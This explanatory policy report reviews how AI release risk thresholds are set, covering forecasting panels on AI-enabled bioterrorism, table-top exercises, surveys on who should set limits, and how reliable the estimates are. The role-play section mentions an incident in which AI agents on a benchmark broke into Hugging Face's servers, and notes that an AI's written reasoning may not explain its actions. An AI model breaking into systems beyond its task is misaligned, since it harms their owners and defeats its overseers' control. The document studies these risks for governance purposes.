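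The range narrowed in the second survey, after the members had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so some may have been responding to the evidence and others to the group. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, gave a somewhat lower median forecast than the whole panel. Their median was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after. Experts elsewhere still disagree about the size of the risk, which Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) describes as hotly debated.

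Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows where some of the disagreement lies. The study covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups, and counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. In its main scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus and helps them write plans that security specialists judge satisfactory. Righetti estimated the risk with a simple model. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates.

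| | Yearly risk, baseline | Yearly risk with AI, before new safeguards | Expected yearly deaths, baseline | Expected yearly deaths with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The brackets give 90% ranges. In Righetti's model, AI multiplies the number of people capable of making a virus by eleven but raises the risk only sevenfold. This is mainly because most of the newly capable people are graduates, who are less likely to try than the biology PhDs who could already make one.

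The difference between the two sets of figures could matter to a threshold, even though they look close. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of a life, and notes that this meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. By the same method, the reviewers' 6,000 extra deaths come to a little over $50 billion, about half that level. The similarity of the medians is also weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers were assessing Righetti's analysis when they gave their own numbers. The studies in this field are not independent of one another either, since Righetti also co-authored the 2025 forecasting study and the laboratory trial.

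The reviewers' answers formed two clusters on the question of whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could cause an epidemic. Some had misread the question, and Righetti gave their answers to it little weight.

Righetti withheld some of the reasoning on this question because it was sensitive, but offered more details to some decision-makers on request. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers of an earlier forecasting tournament collected forecasts of catastrophic risk from pathogens without written reasons, in case the reasons spread dangerous information. This caution is sensible, but it removes written reasons, which the Cybench pilot showed to be one of the best checks on a panel.

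### Evidence from 2026

Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass the virology test, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did find a large benefit outside the laboratory, where novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions and computer-based tasks as novices without it.

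One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found another cause. The models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials or method. Models from 2026 were more accurate.

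That makes the trial's result a poor guide to current models. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, who also work at SecureBio, go further and argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Parry and colleagues' panel expected little change, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If bad advice was holding novices back in 2025, those forecasts could underestimate progress as much as the one for the virology test did.

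Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic blocked the activity, though it had no legal duty to do so. Trained scientists can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills that the trial's participants lacked, so a threshold based on how much AI helps beginners could miss the people it helps most.

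## What do role-play exercises show that estimation panels do not?

An estimation panel can quantify the harm a model might do, but it does not test whether people would apply the rule once a model had crossed the threshold. Organisers can test this with a role-play, usually called a table-top exercise, and record what the players decide and why.

The published exercises give some reason to doubt that rules will work as planned. Officials in three European countries lost time debating whether a simulated crisis was a crisis. In 43 games about a race to build advanced AI, no team held back its final system because of imminent safety concerns. But there have been few such exercises, and their designers' choices favoured some outcomes over others, so they are better for finding ways a rule can fail than for predicting how often it will.

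### How a table-top exercise works

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of exercise. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why, but their choices don't change the story. In a table-top exercise, participants' choices affect what happens next. A full-scale wargame models the situation in more detail, but it can last over a week and take a year to plan.

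Their own table-top exercise, Intelligence Rising, has four teams. Two play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. The rules define what each team needs to win and which outcomes make everyone lose. Each turn stands for about two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team gets only two policy actions per turn, so it has to leave some problems unattended. It can also keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decides what the moves achieve, often by rolling dice, and describes how the world has changed.

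Exercises usually end with a debrief, in which the players discuss what happened. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that players' reasons for their decisions are worth more than the decisions themselves. In an earlier Delphi study on crisis exercises, which Epstein co-wrote, 16 experts put clear objectives, good facilitation and debriefing first, and declined to call realism essential. An exercise on a release threshold therefore doesn't need to simulate a whole company, as long as the players face the decision with the information they would really have.

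### Testing a draft threshold

In this invented example, a developer's draft rule covers any model that breaks into a test network in at least five of ten attempts. The developer may not release such a model until its head of security confirms that the account monitoring works. The players take the parts of the chief executive, the heads of safety, security and sales, and a government official. Each has a private objective. The head of sales, for instance, needs to win a contract that depends on a release this month.

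| Stage | What the facilitator reveals | What the players must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model broke in four times out of ten. On another attempt it was close to succeeding when the test computer failed. | Has the model crossed the threshold? |
| 2 | A rival releases a model that seems equally capable, and the customer threatens to switch. | Release, restrict access or delay? |
| 3 | A minister whose government helped to fund the company asks it not to delay. | Who has the final say? |
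| 4 | An outside tester gives the model more time and reports seven successes in ten. | Withdraw the model, if it is already out? |

Before each discussion, the players privately write down their choice and reasons, as experts do in an estimation panel. The organisers note who first says the model has crossed the threshold, whether anyone asks to repeat the failed attempt, and whether the group applies, reinterprets or rewrites the rule.

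The exercise could quickly expose three gaps in the draft, which has no rule for how to count an interrupted attempt, how long an attempt should last, or whether a rival's release changes anything. The third gap is realistic. Mengesha points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer crosses a capability threshold without them. The developer can close each gap after the players have argued over it.

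It takes many more sessions to find out whether commercial and political pressure makes people break the rule. The organisers would have to give some groups the same test results without stages 2 and 3. Suppose they run six groups, and all three without the pressure apply the rule but only one of the three under pressure does. Even if pressure had no effect and four of the six groups would have applied the rule in either version, random assignment would produce this result one time in five.

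### Officials without an agreed trigger

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organisation RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet. In the first of two turns, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival model appeared with the same abilities but with open weights and few safety constraints.

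The officials had no clear trigger for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. They wanted governments to agree beforehand on escalation thresholds for when to act. These differ from deployment thresholds, but the two are connected because a government that cannot agree on whether it faces a crisis will also be slow to demand restrictions on the model behind it.

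The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT, so they relied on whatever its developer chose to tell them. The state's support for the company made this worse, because acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset. An expert estimating the probability of an attack would normally have no reason to consider whether ministers would welcome the estimate.

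The government then lost the leverage it had in the first turn, because nobody could withdraw the copies of the open-weight rival that were already in circulation. The exercises therefore support a stricter limit for open weights, although they don't show where to set it.

The same issues dominated the discussion in all three countries, so they probably did not come from one unusual group. But every group played the same scenario, in which the organisers had made the state the developer's backer. The officials' call for independent testing also matches the work of the AI Security Institute, which helped to develop the exercises. And the results don't show that agreed thresholds would have saved time, since the officials might have argued just as long about whether events had met them. The organisers could test this by giving only some groups a written trigger.

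The wording of a trigger could cause delays. RAND has used the same format, which it calls "Day After", for American exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. A rule that took effect when a company "develops AGI" would leave the same people arguing over the definition.

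Uncertainty about a threshold can also weaken cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players contribute money to keep the group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players are unsure where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha finds that AI companies' policies have clear internal triggers but do little to coordinate a response with governments and other companies. He proposes that a public authority run a registry where companies, agencies and infrastructure operators would file plans for specified scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and with what resources. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans before a crisis.

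### Companies in a race

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy this technology the chance to delay. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to delay. Ignorance alone does not explain this, because at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players representing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, and then cut corners near the end. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one of them often broke the agreement.

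These results suggest that a release limit is hardest to keep when a company is about to win a race. But the game probably exaggerates the pressure. Teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, so they have no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. A real company expects to still be operating the next year, so it has more reason to wait. OpenAI, for example, did pause some of its internal work on Astra.

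Some teams in the game also paused before they reached AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. A limit may therefore be easier to keep if it applies well before the final product is ready. Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that such pauses are perhaps less realistic.

The designers' assumptions clearly affected another finding, that governments usually react too late. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made technology advance faster than they really expected, to unsettle the players. Actual progress was later closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

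Another problem is that the three facilitators who supplied the observations also helped design the game and write the paper, as they acknowledge. They had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They would probably remember if any team had ever delayed deployment, but their memories are a weaker basis for claims about what "often" or "usually" happened.

The players also had trouble with some of the roles. They came mostly from Europe and the United States, and many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. China's moves in such a game are therefore mainly evidence of how Western players expect China to act.

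### Finding the wrong threat

An exercise can also reveal that a threshold addresses the wrong danger. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop about AI for biosurveillance, the continuous search for disease-causing organisms in samples from people and the environment. Violet teaming combines looking for ways to attack a system (red teaming) with looking for ways to protect it (blue teaming), and also considers the institutions that will use the system.

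The organisers divided the experts into groups of four or five, mixing biologists, AI developers, security analysts and people who run government programmes. Each group followed one hypothetical capability through three sessions of about an hour:

1. As advisers to the US Department of Defense, they chose an AI capability that would make biosurveillance much better.
2. As a well-funded group planning a biological attack, they decided whether that capability was worth acquiring.
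3. As government managers, they worked out how to introduce it while dealing with the dangers they had just found.

Policy discussions at the time often warned that AI tools for biology could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. When the experts played the attackers, they found the capabilities they had chosen of little use for this, and thought using them would make an attack more complicated than using simpler methods. They saw more promise in hacking the system or feeding it false data. A wave of false alarms could distract the authorities from a real attack or destroy their confidence in the system.

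A capability threshold for pathogen design might let through, without extra safeguards, a system that poses a different and more realistic danger. An estimation panel would also miss that danger if its organisers had asked only about pathogen design. It therefore makes sense to hold an exploratory exercise first and use it to choose the panel's questions.

The third session also produced safeguards that a developer might not think of. One group worried that an intruder could make the system display a false laboratory result. Better security would reduce this risk but not remove it, so the group proposed that staff call the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. In another case, policy experts pointed out that a proposal needed legal powers the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group revised the proposal.

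Batalis and colleagues think participants found it easier to discuss the dangers candidly because they knew from the start that a session on solutions would follow. They also found that when the scenario left out details, some groups spent time debating what to focus on, but these open discussions produced the most original ideas. Estimation panels, by contrast, need the details fixed.

This was a single workshop, and its organisers also judged how well it worked. The same experts might have thought of false alarms in an ordinary discussion. These are reasons for caution about the method, but the false alarms are worth guarding against however the group thought of them.

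### Rehearsals inside AI companies

AI companies also rehearse crises in private. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were preparing for a public and political backlash after an AI disaster. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, but its scaling policy, as updated in May 2025, includes incident readiness exercises, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025).

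Curi describes mainly political planning. Executives believe regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe, so they are focusing on educating members of Congress. This has little direct bearing on release limits.

Other rehearsals could be more relevant. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a tabletop exercise that a US government cybersecurity group held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Participants said an attack on a system using AI would need a different response from an ordinary hack. If a company learned from such an exercise that it needed a week to shut off a misused model, it would have a reason to require stronger safeguards before release. But unless companies publish what they learned and what they changed, outsiders can't tell whether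 a rehearsal has affected any threshold.

### The influence of the referee

A referee has to decide whether a player's action succeeds, and Downes-Martin calls the referee the dominant player. Epstein measured how much the referee's rulings can vary, using 378 actions from nine scripted games about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the referee sets a target, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls the same and changed only the referee.

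In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. An AI referee free to set its own target chose 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

Epstein also had AI referees judge all the actions a second time. This changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the referees started from the rulebook and could only adjust it, and 14% to 16% when they had no rulebook. Such changes may not show in the total number of successes. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the reversals cancelled out.

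The effect on the exercise's conclusions depended partly on how many rulings lay behind each one.

| What happened in the game | Rulings behind it | Games where it happened, using the rulebook | Using AI referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actors adopted a condition for releasing future AI agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 or 9 |
| The developer gave outside investigators access to part of the incident | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 or 3 |
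| The next generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators admitted that an AI's written reasoning may not explain its actions | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 or 8 |

The first result is the closest to a deployment threshold, and it hardly depended on the referee. But the players followed a fixed script, so the result does not indicate whether real officials and executives would adopt such a condition. Epstein tested only AI referees and could not establish which rulings were correct. Epstein also runs a company that designs exercises and could profit from wider use of these methods.

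Organisers can limit the referee's influence by setting the method in advance, recording the reason for each ruling, and reporting how many rulings each conclusion depends on. They can also have several people independently estimate an action's chance of success and use the median, or they can write the later stages beforehand. The European exercises seem to have done the latter, introducing the open-weight rival whatever the officials did in the first turn. This leaves less to the referee, but the players' decisions then have less effect on what happens next.

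### Putting the results to use

Even with a perfect referee, one session follows only one of many possible paths. If a player in the invented release exercise had leaked the test results to a newspaper, the later stages would have gone differently. Repeating a scenario helps separate common reactions from accidents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council recommends how the government should respond. A reaction that appears in all four runs is unlikely to come from one forceful player, but it could still come from the way the designers wrote the scenario.

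Repeating an exercise also does not give the players anything to lose. Someone playing a chief executive can delay a release without angering real investors, or approve one without answering to real victims. This could make players more cautious or more reckless than real executives, so it is unclear how to correct for the bias. Mengesha suggests attaching a real cost to the plans that companies file in the proposed registry. A company could post a bond and lose the money if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

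These weaknesses matter most when someone uses an exercise to predict behaviour, and much less when an exercise uncovers a fault that anyone can confirm, such as a rule with no instructions for counting an interrupted test or an official who lacks the legal power to act.

Exercises can also give estimation panels new quantities to consider. In the earlier ransomware example, the level 3 model's expected harm was $69 million a year with account monitoring and $111 million without it, and the tolerance was $100 million. Those figures assume the monitoring is either working or absent for the whole year. Suppose that in an exercise the monitoring fails and the players argue for four weeks about who may restrict access. If harm accumulates evenly over the year, the delay adds about $3 million, which keeps the total within the tolerance. For a model that could help someone shut down a power grid,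 the same delay might be unacceptable, because a single successful attack would cause too much harm.

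## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Experts in viruses or software can estimate the harm an AI model might cause, but their knowledge does not give them special authority to decide how much danger other people should bear. That limit could be set by the companies that build the models, governments, panels drawn from several groups, or the people the models might harm. In the main survey on this question, experts favoured mixed panels but disagreed about what a panel should base its limit on.

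### The possible deciders

Companies know their models best and can act within days, but they collect the profits from a release while other people bear most of the harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, participants judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned the most responsibility for reducing those risks to general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. A company could at least ask the public or a regulator how much risk is acceptable, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence in one company's framework that it had asked either.

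A government can hold every company to the same limit, so that a careful developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one. In a democracy, voters can also replace the government. But a government may want the model for itself. In the European role-plays, the officials found it harder to act against a developer because their own state had backed it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a similar concern about the United States, where military priorities increasingly shape AI policy. It warns that officials may come to judge risk by what protects the state rather than by what individuals would accept. The risk researcher Starr associated that approach with autocracies and armed forces. A government also answers only to its own citizens, but viruses and computer worms can harm people in other countries.

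A mixed panel combines technical knowledge with the views of affected groups, and no single interest controls it. But someone has to choose its members, and voters can't remove them. Some of these discussions are also private. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes closed-door sessions at a meeting in Athens, where participants discussed which AI risks are unacceptable and how diplomats might establish enforceable red lines. Privacy may help people speak frankly, but it prevents outsiders from checking whose arguments prevailed.

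The people who might suffer the harm arguably have the strongest claim to decide. An estimation panel could supply much of the technical knowledge they lack. A harder problem is that a frontier model could affect most of the world, and there is no obvious way to consult so many people.

### The OECD and GovAI survey

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who should set thresholds and how. The authors came from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 (43.8%) took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any of them. These are the average ratings for the statements about who should set thresholds, which between 126 and 128 people answered:

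| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts opposed leaving the decision to companies much more strongly than they opposed leaving it to governments. Their support for panels is less surprising because most of the seats would go to academia, the public sector, business and civil society, which each supplied between 20% and 26% of the respondents.

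The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Yet they supported input from AI companies (1.12) more than input from the general public (0.66), with input from the people most affected by the risks in between (1.04). Some respondents worried that the public, including those most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

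The experts agreed that thresholds need a justification (1.42) but not on what it should be. For risk thresholds, they gave almost the same modest support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about using the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. That approach has a weakness for AI, since drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

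Many were also unsure about expressing thresholds as numbers. The average rating was 0.62, but 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (average rating 1.22). They were evenly balanced on whether risk estimates are too unreliable to support a strict ban on releasing any system that exceeds a threshold.

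Private-sector respondents differed from the rest on some questions that affect companies directly. They were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others favoured it (0.70). They leaned against separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42), which the others supported (0.52). A panel's conclusions could therefore depend on how many of its members come from industry.

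Schuett and colleagues warn that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Some participants did question this. The results are therefore better evidence of how experts would design thresholds than of whether they want them.

A public consultation on the OECD's website drew 45 participants. They included prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, so the results reveal little about the wider public's views. When asked how to set thresholds, 12 participants recommended expert assessment, 10 recommended scenario planning and 8 public consultation.

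### Borrowing a limit from aviation or nuclear power

Copying a limit from another industry might seem to avoid the argument about who decides. The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed this option at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris with representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies, research organisations and the EU's AI Office. They summarised the session in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*.

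The American limit in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would have one such failure every ten years on average. The flight-hour is a useful unit because regulators can count the hours, and an hour in one airliner is much like an hour in another. AI has no obvious equivalent. Under a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations, a service that handled a billion conversations a day could cause a catastrophe every day.

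Participants had other reasons to doubt that such limits would transfer. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, so the harm they could do is hard to estimate. Others pointed out that the nuclear industry was still new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

This is a good reply to the argument from novelty. Before it has any accident records, a society can decide how many deaths it would tolerate. It needs the records only to check whether a particular reactor or AI model stays within that limit. But this reply doesn't address the argument about general-purpose models, whose possible failures are much harder to list than a reactor's.

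Britain's nuclear standard may be easier to adapt because it allows for more judgement. If the yearly risk of death is between the upper limit of one in 10,000 and the lower limit of one in a million, the operator must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A developer under the same rule couldn't release a model just because its risk was below the upper limit. If better account monitoring cost $1 million and prevented $20 million of losses, the developer would have to install it. The experts in the OECD and GovAI survey supported an upper limit (1.25), a lower limit (0.91) and this principle for the range between them (0.90).

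Participants in Paris acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgements, which numbers can hide. Aviation's risk limit suits an activity that passengers choose and whose benefits are familiar. Applying the same figure to AI would assume that people value AI as much as flying and have as much choice about the danger. Someone would still have to decide whether those assumptions are right.

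### Is a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable?

The 2026 Delphi study compared AI with other industries differently, by looking at the risk from AI as a whole instead of from a single model. In late 2025, experts estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause over the next five years. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

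The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

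| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These probabilities can't simply be added, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall into both of the top two categories.

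*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". MIT's summary of the study for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, changes "many" to "most established". The study doesn't quote a numerical limit from any of these frameworks.

British and Dutch nuclear standards lead to opposite conclusions about this risk. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. If the catastrophe killed one million of the world's eight billion people, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would be about one in 400,000. That lies between Britain's two limits, so the risk could be tolerable if nobody could reduce it at a reasonable cost. The Dutch rule for large accidents allows only a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of a thousand deaths. A 2% chance is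 20 million times higher than that, and it is a chance of a million deaths. Both comparisons are inexact because these limits apply to individual plants, while the experts were judging AI across the world.

The definition of catastrophe makes the comparison even harder, because an event can qualify without killing anyone. GovAI gives the example of a 20% rise in cybercrime, which would cost about $100 billion a year and roughly meet the financial threshold. The organisers raised that threshold from $10 billion after their pilot because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. A limit on deaths from reactor accidents is a poor guide to acceptable financial losses, and the published probabilities don't separate deaths from financial losses.

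The sample may also have inflated the estimates. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, of whom 163 completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to volunteer. Experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. These experts may have been especially concerned about their own subject. The organisers acknowledge these problems and call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

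How much an overestimate matters depends on the standard. If the experts overestimated the risk tenfold, each person's yearly risk in the example above would be one in four million, which is broadly acceptable under the British standard. The chance of a million deaths would still be two million times the Dutch limit. The study therefore supports calling a risk "intolerable" if a substantial part of the estimated risk concerns mass deaths and the standard limits large accidents, but it does not show that all 18 risks are intolerable under every standard.

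The experts estimated probabilities and judged who was vulnerable and who was responsible. They never called these risks intolerable, and the organisers added the comparison with other frameworks. A future study could ask each expert what chance of catastrophe they would accept, but their answers would deserve no more weight than those of any other 272 people.

### Berkeley's recommendations

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, try to define intolerable risk more generally. They include severe harm to public safety or human rights, economic loss, inequality, and unwelcome changes to a society's values. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only capabilities that people could misuse. After a workshop and written comments, they added risks that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination.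 Who participates can therefore affect which harms a threshold covers, before anyone discusses how strict it should be.

Under the Berkeley researchers' proposal, researchers and civil society would assess how severe the harms to society could be, regulators would decide what severity is acceptable, and developers would have to show that their models stay within the limits. Industry would not set the limits alone, because tolerance for risk differs between institutions and countries. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

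They also want wide safety margins. For an open-weight model, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. Some thresholds should disregard safeguards, because users can easily get around most of them.

These recommendations still leave the hardest choices to someone else. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources, but "substantial" means only greater than detectable. An example for misinformation uses "x%" and "y%" in place of actual limits. The researchers say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but that regulators should weigh smaller risks against benefits. Which risks are intolerable depends partly on what a regulator measures. A regulator that counts deaths might accept a system that one that measures quality of life would reject.

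### Asking the public

Members of the public could help choose the missing figures for acceptable risk, but their answers depend heavily on the question. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians, in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

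These answers imply very different limits on risk. Respondents give up nothing by asking for AI to be as safe as flying. When the question included large benefits in return for the risk, up to half may have been willing to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, far more than an aviation regulator would allow.

Noetel, who also helped lead the Delphi study, compares the present risk from AI to five large airliners crashing every day. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times higher would mean about 600,000 deaths a year. But the forecasts behind the comparison give a chance of catastrophe by 2100, so the figure is apparently an average that includes a small probability of an enormous loss. People might feel differently about that than about daily crashes, and a survey gives them little time to think about the difference.

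Citizens' assemblies give people more time. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 randomly selected residents deliberated for four days and produced 20 proposals. The proposals centre on privacy, transparency and human control, not on how much catastrophic risk to accept. EPFL AI Center also reports that, in an accompanying survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, 42% trusted the Swiss authorities and 10% trusted technology companies. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes the recommendations from a one-day event in Edinburgh, where 99 participants discussed AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight.

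*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity, is independent of AI companies and national governments, and influences how fast frontier AI develops. This would address the problem of risks that cross borders, but the assembly would still need some governments to enforce its decisions.

A blog post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, suggests a narrower role for an assembly, which would decide in advance how much risk society should bear and for what purposes, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. It would not diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. It could agree beforehand on what officials may do in an emergency. That might shorten arguments like the one in the invented role-play,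 where players spent four weeks debating who could restrict access to a model.

The post cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as a precedent for an assembly on AI risk. The convention's members turned an existing long-term emissions target into policy proposals, whereas an AI assembly would have to choose its own target.

A scenario could make that choice more concrete. In the earlier ransomware example, expected losses were $50 million a year without the AI model, $69 million if the developer released it with account monitoring, and $120 million if it published the weights. An assembly could weigh these figures against the model's benefits, then discuss which release it would accept and on what conditions. Because the model is hypothetical, the assembly could set the limit before a real product depended on the answer. Members who own small businesses might accept the monitored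 release only if the developer compensated victims, a condition that an estimate of total losses would not reveal.

The organisers could then keep the losses at $69 million but move them from small companies to hospitals. If members no longer accepted the release, a single limit in dollars would be too crude, and the regulator would need a separate limit for attacks on hospitals.

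## How reliable are the results?

Suppose a panel puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1%. The figure is repeatable if another panel with the same material would reach much the same answer. The experts are well calibrated if events they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. The figure is valid if it measures what the release decision depends on. A panel can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Experts who have all read the same mistaken report will agree closely, and experts who predict a model's test scores perfectly may know little about what criminals would do with it.

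### Would another panel agree?

Studies of AI risk give mixed evidence on whether different groups reach the same result. *Scalable Delphi* reports that the two groups in the Cybench pilot ended up an average of 16.6 percentage points apart on the same puzzles. But the two surveys of epidemic risk, with 68 and 77 members, both produced a median of 0.3%. Group size probably explains much of the difference, since one unusual member hardly moves the median of 70 people. Role-play results can also vary with the referee, because a different referee can reverse the outcome of a player's action.

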